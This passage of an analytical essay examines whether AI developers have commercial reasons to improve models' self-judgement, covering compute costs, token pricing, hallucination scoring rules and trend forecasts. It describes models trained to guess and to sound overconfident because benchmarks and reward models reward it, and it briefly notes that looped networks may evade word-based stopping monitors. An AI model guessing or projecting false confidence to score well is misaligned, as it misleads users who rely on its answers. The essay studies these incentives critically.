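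The router's record is weak evidence about metacognition, because a separate program made the choice before the reasoning began and neither model judged its own work. Calculations by Guan and colleagues showed that even a perfect choice at that point would miss much of the possible saving. But the episode does show that a developer can want automatic judgement, build it for hundreds of millions of users and then withdraw it from most of them. It also shows that better allocation doesn't always reduce costs. Few free users had been choosing a reasoning model, so sending their hard questions to one used more computing.

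Raschka still calls automatic selection of the effort level the holy grail. He expects effort to remain an explicit setting in the near future, but one that the software around a model increasingly chooses and users can overrule.

### What computing costs a developer

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show in unusual detail what a developer spends. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's computing bill as follows. The free-use figure is an upper estimate, and the research figure is a lower estimate.

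| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion |
| All computing | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude | up to $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and Anthropic's own use | at least $5.93 billion |

Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers, down from 88 cents a year earlier. In 2024 it spent more than it took in. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* puts its gross margin that year, the share of revenue left after server costs, at minus 94%. The company was therefore under much more pressure to make each answer cheaper two years ago than it is now.

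The current 85% margin overstates the business's profitability because it excludes the cost of developing the models. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would lower the margin to about 55.5%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but models do go out of date quickly. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last three of those months.

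OpenAI may be under more pressure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. These costs include research, so they don't show whether OpenAI loses money on each answer.

Computing is also scarce. Anthropic says in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than computing under long contracts. This spending and a donation programme were the two main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donations and payments in shares, the company made a profit, but its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according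 to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

The computing shortage may not last. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and much of it stretching to 2045. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its products is close to saturation. If so, Anthropic could end up with more computing than it can sell, and saving tokens would be worth much less.

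### Who gains from a 40% cut in tokens

Suppose a developer's model can do the same work with 40% fewer tokens, and that this cuts computing costs by 40%. The developer's gain depends on how it charges. In this invented example, one customer pays $20 a month for a subscription and uses $12 of computing, while another pays $10 for tokens that cost the developer $4.

| How the customer pays | Developer's margin before | Margin after |
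|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $8.00 | $12.80 |
| By the token, same price per token | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| By the token, price per token raised by 40% | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $10 for the completed task | $6.00 | $7.60 |

With the subscription, the developer keeps the whole saving. If it charges by the token, the customer's bill falls from $10 to $6 while the developer's cost falls from $4 to $2.40, so the developer loses $2.40 of margin. At the same price per token, the developer would recover that margin only if the customer did two thirds more work, which would bring the number of tokens back to where it started. If the developer instead charged 40% more per token, it would earn the same margin as before, and the customer would pay $8.40 for the same work, still $1.60 less than before.

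Anthropic makes most of its money by selling tokens. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from companies that pay according to use. If customers had used 40% fewer tokens of every kind that half-year and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would have saved at most $0.95 billion on serving them and lost about $5.2 billion in revenue. In practice, more efficient reasoning would change both figures less, because customers also pay for the text the model reads and for its final answers.

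Despite this apparent reason to leave its models wordy, Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40%, through a lower price and better efficiency, without reducing the company's margins. Competition probably explains much of this. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models can do most office work equally well, so customers choose the cheapest. Many of Anthropic's customers can also cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If a developer refuses to save tokens, a customer could move to a rival that charges $6 for the same job, so the developer's choice may be between a margin of $3.60 and nothing.

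Growth has also more than made up for lower prices so far. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The filing doesn't show how much of the extra use came from the lower prices.

The example also assumes that a developer stops paying for computing it doesn't need. Anthropic can't easily do this, because it buys most of its capacity far in advance and the cost in a given quarter doesn't change with demand. If the saved capacity stood idle, the margin on the subscription would stay at $8 and the margin on the tokens would fall to $2.

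When other customers are waiting, however, machines that handled 100 of the $10 jobs can now handle about 167. At the old price per token, they still bring in $1,000 because they produce the same number of tokens. If tokens are priced 40% higher, each job costs the customer $8.40 and the machines bring in $1,400. The computing still costs $400, so the margin rises from $600 to $1,000. The developer can also use the spare capacity to avoid expensive short-term rentals.

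Anthropic can also give the freed capacity to its researchers, since it treats computing as one pool for all its work. Research may offer the larger saving, because training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's computing in the first half of 2026, and reinforcement learning requires a model to write many attempts. Saving tokens there, or on free users, doesn't reduce the developer's revenue.

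A change in pricing could also strengthen the motive. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst expects the industry to move towards charging for each completed task. The developer would then keep the saving, as it does with a subscription.

### Reliability in paid work

Herd gives a second commercial motive, which is that metacognition should make models more reliable at valuable work. He expects developers to earn more from models used in systems that do people's jobs than from chatbots, because correct answers are worth more than pleasing ones in that kind of work.

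An agent that flags its uncertain work can save a company much more money than one that uses fewer tokens. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong, and each uncaught mistake costs the company $50. If nobody catches any of them, the company loses $2,500. Now suppose the agent flags the entries it is unsure of, which include 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. Having a person check these 135 entries at $2 each costs $270, and the ten remaining mistakes cost $500, so the company saves $1,730. If the tokens for each entry cost five cents, the whole job uses $50 of tokens, and a 40% cut would save $20.

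The value here comes from the model's ability to identify which entries are likely to be wrong. Checking 135 entries at random would catch about seven mistakes and save only about $68. The company would pay for that ability, which a smaller model or a cheaper chip wouldn't provide.

Customers have good reason to care whether a model can judge its own answers, because when it makes a mistake, the company that deployed it is responsible for the consequences, as Observer's article on the prospectus notes. But they can also get reliability in other ways, such as a more accurate model or an independent check. In programming, automatic tests catch many errors whether or not the model flagged them. Self-judgement is most useful in work where mistakes have serious consequences and answers are hard to check, such as legal research. It is also hardest to train there, because few answers have been marked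 right or wrong.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Developers also compete on published tests, and most of these tests reward incautious answers, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the paper's four authors are at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues trace language models' false statements to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce plausible text, but some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern that would let it work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but developers tune their models to do well on tests that give no credit for that answer. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave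 it no credit.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering, which is above zero only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

With k = 0, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. With k = 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index, that chance must be above 50%. With k = 3 it must be above 75%, and with k = 9 it must be above 90%.

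Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it scores 70 on average by guessing the rest and 60 by abstaining. If each wrong answer loses three points (k = 3), guessing scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 on average, and abstaining still scores 60.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it announced the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. With k = 1, the newer model scores −4 and the older one −51.

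Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't be enough while all the others reward guessing. They propose instead to change the scoring of the main tests and state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, which would set how confident a model should be before it answers. This would reward monitoring as well as caution, because a model can't apply a 75% threshold unless it can estimate which of its answers are at least 75% likely to be right.

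Public tests that don't penalise errors give developers less reason to train models to guess than it may seem, because a developer doesn't have to train its model on a test's scoring rule. It can penalise mistakes in training, let the model abstain when customers use it, and instruct it to answer every question on those tests. OpenAI has already accepted a two-point loss of accuracy in its newer model in exchange for far fewer mistakes.

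### Users who prefer confident answers

People's preferences may push models in the same direction as the tests. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores to train the language model further. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined such comparisons in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

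Length can have a similar effect. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A developer that shortens its model's explanations could lose some of its users' trust without making the model any worse.

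In the same experiments, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. So users can benefit from accurate expressions of doubt, even if they wouldn't choose them when quickly comparing two answers.

These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and a preference between two short answers may not predict which product a company buys. One of Herd's readers suggested that better metacognition would clearly reduce errors in programming but make little difference to conversation, where flattering mistakes can go unpunished. Herd agreed that the pull towards pleasing answers would remain. Whether developers gain more from reducing errors or from pleasing users probably depends on the customer, since a business that uses a model to process invoices notices mistakes sooner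 than someone who asks a chatbot to settle an argument.

### Cheaper ways to save computing

A developer can lower costs in many ways that don't involve self-judgement, such as building a better small model. For requests of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens written by Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with $5 for Haiku 4.5, and the new model also does much better on the tests that Anthropic published. Anthropic's costs may not have fallen as much as its price, but a tenfold reduction is far more than the 2.7-fold gain that a perfect monitor could achieve in the example of 100 questions.

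Another approach is to design the network differently. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini uses looping, in which the network passes each token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. Xataka reports, from tests by Artificial Analysis, that it matches the open model Qwen3.8-27B on a general index of ability. It writes 38% more tokens than Qwen but needs about 2.8 times less computing, so each token takes only about a quarter as much. Comparing token counts alone would wrongly suggest that Inkling 2 Mini needs more computing.

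Looping may also make outside control harder. Some stopping methods work by detecting words such as "wait" in the reasoning, and a network that does more of its thinking between words may give them fewer signals to use.

Developers can also pay less for the same computing. After years of investment, Anthropic has built software that decides which kind of chip should run each piece of work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It is also setting up dedicated data centres, partly to replace expensive short-term rentals. These savings apply to every token and avoid the risk, always present with early stopping, that a model stops before solving a problem it would otherwise have solved.

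Saving tokens is worth less as tokens get cheaper. At $10 per million, a monitor that saves 5,000 tokens per question saves five cents. If better chips halve the price, it saves two and a half cents, but a lost answer costs as much as before. The project could also cost more than it saves if it takes researchers away from the next release and delays it, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old.

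But the different savings can be combined. Caveman retrained Inkling-2-Mini, the same looped model, to use 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens at one of its high effort settings. If that figure and the one from Artificial Analysis held for the same tasks, the retrained model would need about a fifth as much computing as Qwen3.8-27B. As long as demand exceeds supply, developers can use every saving they find.

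### Advertised hallucination rates

OpenAI's advertising suggests that customers care how often models make confident mistakes. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI advertised a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figures had changed. About three hours after the first version, Astra's rate was 2% and Sol's was 9.4%. By the next day both had returned to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on the model gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

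A change of two percentage points may be ordinary noise, but it was about half the rate OpenAI was advertising. Without seeing the questions and the scoring rule, a customer can't tell whether a low rate comes from knowledge, caution, good self-judgement or an easy test. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, using much harder questions and a different definition. A developer that competes on a figure from its own private test has a reason to improve that figure, but better monitoring is only one way to do so.

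Independent tests that penalise mistakes give a better incentive, because developers can't choose the questions. But they reward knowledge and caution as well as monitoring. A test that compared the AUROC of models with similar accuracy would reward monitoring more directly, but it would be harder to explain in an advertisement.

### An incentive to cut costs and an incentive to improve metacognition

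Herd is right that developers want more from each model. Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5.2 for its cost and speed, developers have built elaborate training for effort settings, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to write less by default. But wanting lower costs doesn't give developers a particular reason to improve metacognition. Better chips, smaller models, looping and a plain length penalty also lower costs, and developers can measure their effects more easily.

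Cutting costs is a reason to improve self-judgement in particular only where other methods can't save the same money. This is most likely in long agent tasks. Their difficulty is hard to predict, so neither the user nor a router can set the right budget at the start, and an agent that doesn't detect that it is stuck can waste millions of tokens. But the developer gains most from the saving if it charges a fixed price or has other customers waiting.

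Reliability gives developers a more direct reason to work on this, since a customer who wants to know which entries to check needs a model that can tell its good work from its bad. In the invoice example, the amounts at stake are also nearly a hundred times larger. But buyers can't easily judge this ability from the accuracy scores, prices and advertised error rates they see, and they may prefer the answer that sounds more certain.

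The commercial evidence therefore suggests that developers will do some work on metacognition, especially for agents that do paid work, but not that they will make it a priority. Many products still have effort settings that let users choose how hard the model should think, a sign that developers haven't solved the problem. If models could reliably judge how much thought a question needs, users would only have to say how much they care about cost, speed and accuracy.

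## Trend data and forecasts: how soon progress might come

Developers can have good reasons to work on metacognition and still make slow progress. Estimating when models will get better at it requires knowing how fast they have improved so far.

### What a dated forecast would need

To predict when progress will come, forecasters need a measure of metacognition applied in the same way to several generations of models. They also need a target, such as the level people reach, and a way to subtract the improvement that came from scaling.

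Suppose researchers choose questions so that every model gets 80% of them right, and find an average AUROC of 0.70 in January and 0.74 in July. At that rate, models would reach a target of 0.90 two years after July. But if each figure could be off by 0.02, the true rise could be anywhere from zero to 0.08. Models would reach the target within 11 months if the rise were 0.08, and never if it were zero. A useful forecast would need many more than two measurements.

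No published series meets all these conditions. Artificial Analysis tests hallucination rates most regularly, but the rates depend on both self-judgement and willingness to answer, and the questions changed in October 2026. The rates also vary widely from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months after Sol and was also more accurate. In November, the company measured 59% for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the revised questions, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a rate of zero by the middle of that month.

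Removing the effect of scale is harder still, because leading developers keep the size of their models secret. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of test results, lists that model's parameter count as undisclosed. Forecasters therefore have to use trends in cost, token use and research skill. Better metacognition could improve all of these, but so could many other things.

### Falling prices

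The longest of these trends comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For each date, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost includes all the tokens a model uses, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, so reasoning less lowers a model's measured cost.

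In one example, reaching a certain score on a graduate-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. (Epoch AI calls the score 75%, but counts guessing as zero, so it means getting 81.25% of the multiple-choice questions right.)

Luna probably didn't achieve this by judging well when to stop. At launch it cost $6 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. At that price, $0.0004 buys 67 tokens, and at a fifth of the price it would buy only about 330. Luna must have answered most questions with little or no written reasoning, which a user can bring about by lowering the effort setting.

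Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to how a model thinks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. The rate also depends heavily on the test. An earlier estimate that the paper cites was 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on the 2024 AIME. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a score falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach it and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies may charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early fall comes from lower profit margins rather than from less computing per answer.

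Prices are falling so fast that a gain from metacognition would be hard to see. Xiang and colleagues' check on whether a model had reasoned enough cut token use by 35%, which saves about as much as two months of falling prices. The perfect stopping rule that Guan and colleagues calculated needed only 14.2% of the tokens, but even that would save about as much as nine months of falling prices, and a developer could make that saving only once.

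Artificial Analysis reported an even faster change in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. That cost depends on the number of tokens used and their price. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model in OpenAI's cheaper line. If the same ratio held for GPT-6.2 Sol, its lower price would cut the cost per task to 40% of GPT-6 Astra's, and it would have to use 62.5% fewer tokens to reach 15%. GPT-6.2 Sol may also be a smaller model with better training, and we can't separate these causes using the cost per task alone.

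### Tokens per task

Token counts don't depend on prices or chips, so they are a closer measure of how efficiently a model reasons. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. The equal scores make it fair to compare how much the models wrote, but they come from different developers and could differ in almost every other respect.

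Results for successive models from one developer are closer to a trend. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives figures for two Claude models, and Artificial Analysis compared two OpenAI models in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a result from the company's own test of long professional projects.

| Older and newer model | Test | Score | Output tokens |
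|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Intelligence Index | higher | about twice as many |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index | 55 to 59 | 16,000 to 15,000 per task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Coding Agent Index | 55 to 62 | about two thirds fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's GDPval v2 | up 6.2 points | 22% fewer |

OpenAI's models have been getting better results from fewer tokens, while Anthropic's step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 went the other way. But these rows can't form a single series, because the tests differ. Even the Intelligence Index changes often. On 4 September, for example, Artificial Analysis changed how it sampled and graded some of the component tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July and 47 in September. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 in September to 57 later in the year, while its cost per task rose from $3.26 to $6.24, although the price per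 token stayed the same.

Token use also depends on the effort setting. On the later version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 at high effort with 25.6 million tokens in total, and 55 again at the next setting up with 32.3 million. The maximum setting added two points and used 54.3 million. If a developer simply lowered its maximum, its next model would look more efficient in a comparison of top settings. A better series would keep the tests fixed and track how many tokens each new model needs to reach the same score. Artificial Analysis could produce one, since it already tests models at several effort levels.

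That series still wouldn't isolate metacognition. In the coding comparison, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens but cost about 15% more per task, partly because its tokens were more expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger network, OpenAI may have saved tokens through scaling, by using more computation for each one.

Using fewer steps can also mean stopping too early. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about 45 Elo points lower. On the usual Elo scale, a model that far behind wins about 44% of head-to-head comparisons.

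### Efficiency in choosing experiments

The fastest trend is in research, where knowing what to try next and when to drop an idea can save a lot of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight unpublished machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

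Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. A model's score is the amount of computing the expert's attempt needed divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert's attempt took 40 hours of computing and the model's took 20, the model scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 2.3. Scores among the leading models of each period doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The three-month estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, which is equivalent to growth of about 5-fold to 130-fold over a year.

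Choosing experiments well surely takes some metacognition, because a researcher has to judge whether an apparent improvement is real. The models were worse at this than people. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed and rarely abandoned an idea halfway through. It still scored about 1.7, although the uncertainty is wide enough that it may not have beaten the experts. Better judgement of their own results probably wasn't the main reason the models' scores rose so quickly.

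More reasoning explains some of the differences between scores. The 40-hour budget covers only the experiments, so a model can spend more time thinking between them, up to an overall limit of 120 hours. When software made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited, its score rose by 38% and the total cost by 53%. The gain is uncertain, but it would equal about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. In these runs the model often predicted results in numbers and listed what would make it stop an experiment early. It evidently had these habits already and used them more when it had to write more. This fits Herd's idea of unused ability, though bringing it out took extra tokens.

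The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results and ignoring how much computing each model used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, without accelerating. The three-month figure therefore describes how quickly models reach a given result, not how good their best work is.

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the scores against general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it would be worth doing the same for metacognition. Research efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. If a measure of self-judgement rose faster than general ability in the same way, that would be evidence that something other than overall progress was improving it. However, general ability is not the same as scale, and Jaffe and Sherburn think research efficiency itself may be improving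 as a by-product of general gains.

### Why laboratory results don't supply dates

Experiments on self-judgement test how well models manage their own thinking more directly than any of these trends do, but arranging the experiments by date doesn't produce a trend. Many, including Cacioli's, used small open models that were already old at the time, so a paper's date is weak evidence of what the best models could do when it came out.

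Different studies use different measures. Liu and colleagues sort them into several families, including psychological measures such as the M-ratio, measures of confidence, readings of a model's internal activity, and scores invented for a single task. Nobody has a way to convert a gain on one measure into a gain on another.

Weak comparisons, such as the one Dong and colleagues made without a fixed length limit, make the size of a gain uncertain. Progress on narrow tasks, such as the digit puzzles Sha and colleagues used, may have little to do with progress in legal or medical work.

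Researchers also seldom ask what the same computing would have achieved if used for scaling. Shi and colleagues' gains with GPT-5-mini, for instance, came at a low effort setting. This matters for a forecast because if the next ordinary model will bring the same improvement in three months, a special method moves the date forward by three months at most.

Developers publish little about their methods, such as how OpenAI's effort settings work, so a research result may be an early sign of a future product or a rediscovery of something customers already use.

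### From published idea to product

Researchers could estimate when the idea in a promising paper will reach customers if they knew how long ideas usually take. That delay is hard to measure, as length control shows. Horvitz and Breese worked out the theory in 1990, De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a token penalty in 2024, and by mid-2026 Thinking Machines had released Inkling, which it trained with a similar penalty. The delay is about 36 years counting from the theory, but roughly two counting from its use in language models. Thinking Machines also may not have taken the idea from either paper.

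Sometimes the product comes before the paper. OpenAI's models already had effort levels when He and colleagues published ThinkDial in 2025. Learned abstention followed a similar order. When Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests should stop rewarding guesses, OpenAI already had a model that often declined to answer. A forecast that added a typical delay to that paper's date would have been too late.

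Looking only at successful products also leaves out the methods that never became products. Suppose that two out of ten published methods reach customers after a year and the other eight never do. The average delay among the successes is one year, but that would be a bad forecast for a new method, which has an 80% chance of never reaching customers. A product can also disappear after release, as OpenAI's router did for most users within about four months.

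The cases suggest that a developer can adopt a simple change to its rewards within a couple of years if it wants to. They are a poor guide to how long a change would take if it required a new kind of training data or a different network.

### Forecasts that name a date

Jaffe and Sherburn make a projection with a date for a skill that resembles monitoring. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each new score. They measured the error relative to how much the scores had been changing. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21, because scores vary by chance between runs.

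Models have closed about half of that gap since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. That is much slower than doubling every three months. The curve also can't show progress stalling halfway, because Jaffe and Sherburn fixed its lower end at the best possible error. Predicting how an experiment will turn out is related to monitoring, but it isn't the same skill. A model could become good at it by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at noticing its own mistakes.

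Dates like these also depend heavily on the trend used to calculate them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of recent progress into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI development, its median date for AI that far surpasses people moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

Herd wrote that near-future models would probably narrow or close the gap between their metacognition and people's, but he gave no date and doubted that published studies help with the timing. He had reasons to expect progress but no measured rate of it. He also expected people who use coding agents such as Claude Code to experiment with their own scaffolds. Much of that work would never appear in a paper, which makes the timing even harder to track.

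Predicting that models will narrow the gap with people is a much weaker claim than predicting that they will close it. One release with better self-judgement would narrow it, and the drop in wrong guesses from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may be an example, if greater caution doesn't fully explain it. Any date for closing the gap would be a guess, because forecasters would first need to know how wide it is, and the revised version of Kargupta and colleagues' study supports only part of Herd's view of its width. It is reasonable to expect some further improvement in the next year or two, given how often developers release new models and how many methods they have yet to combine.
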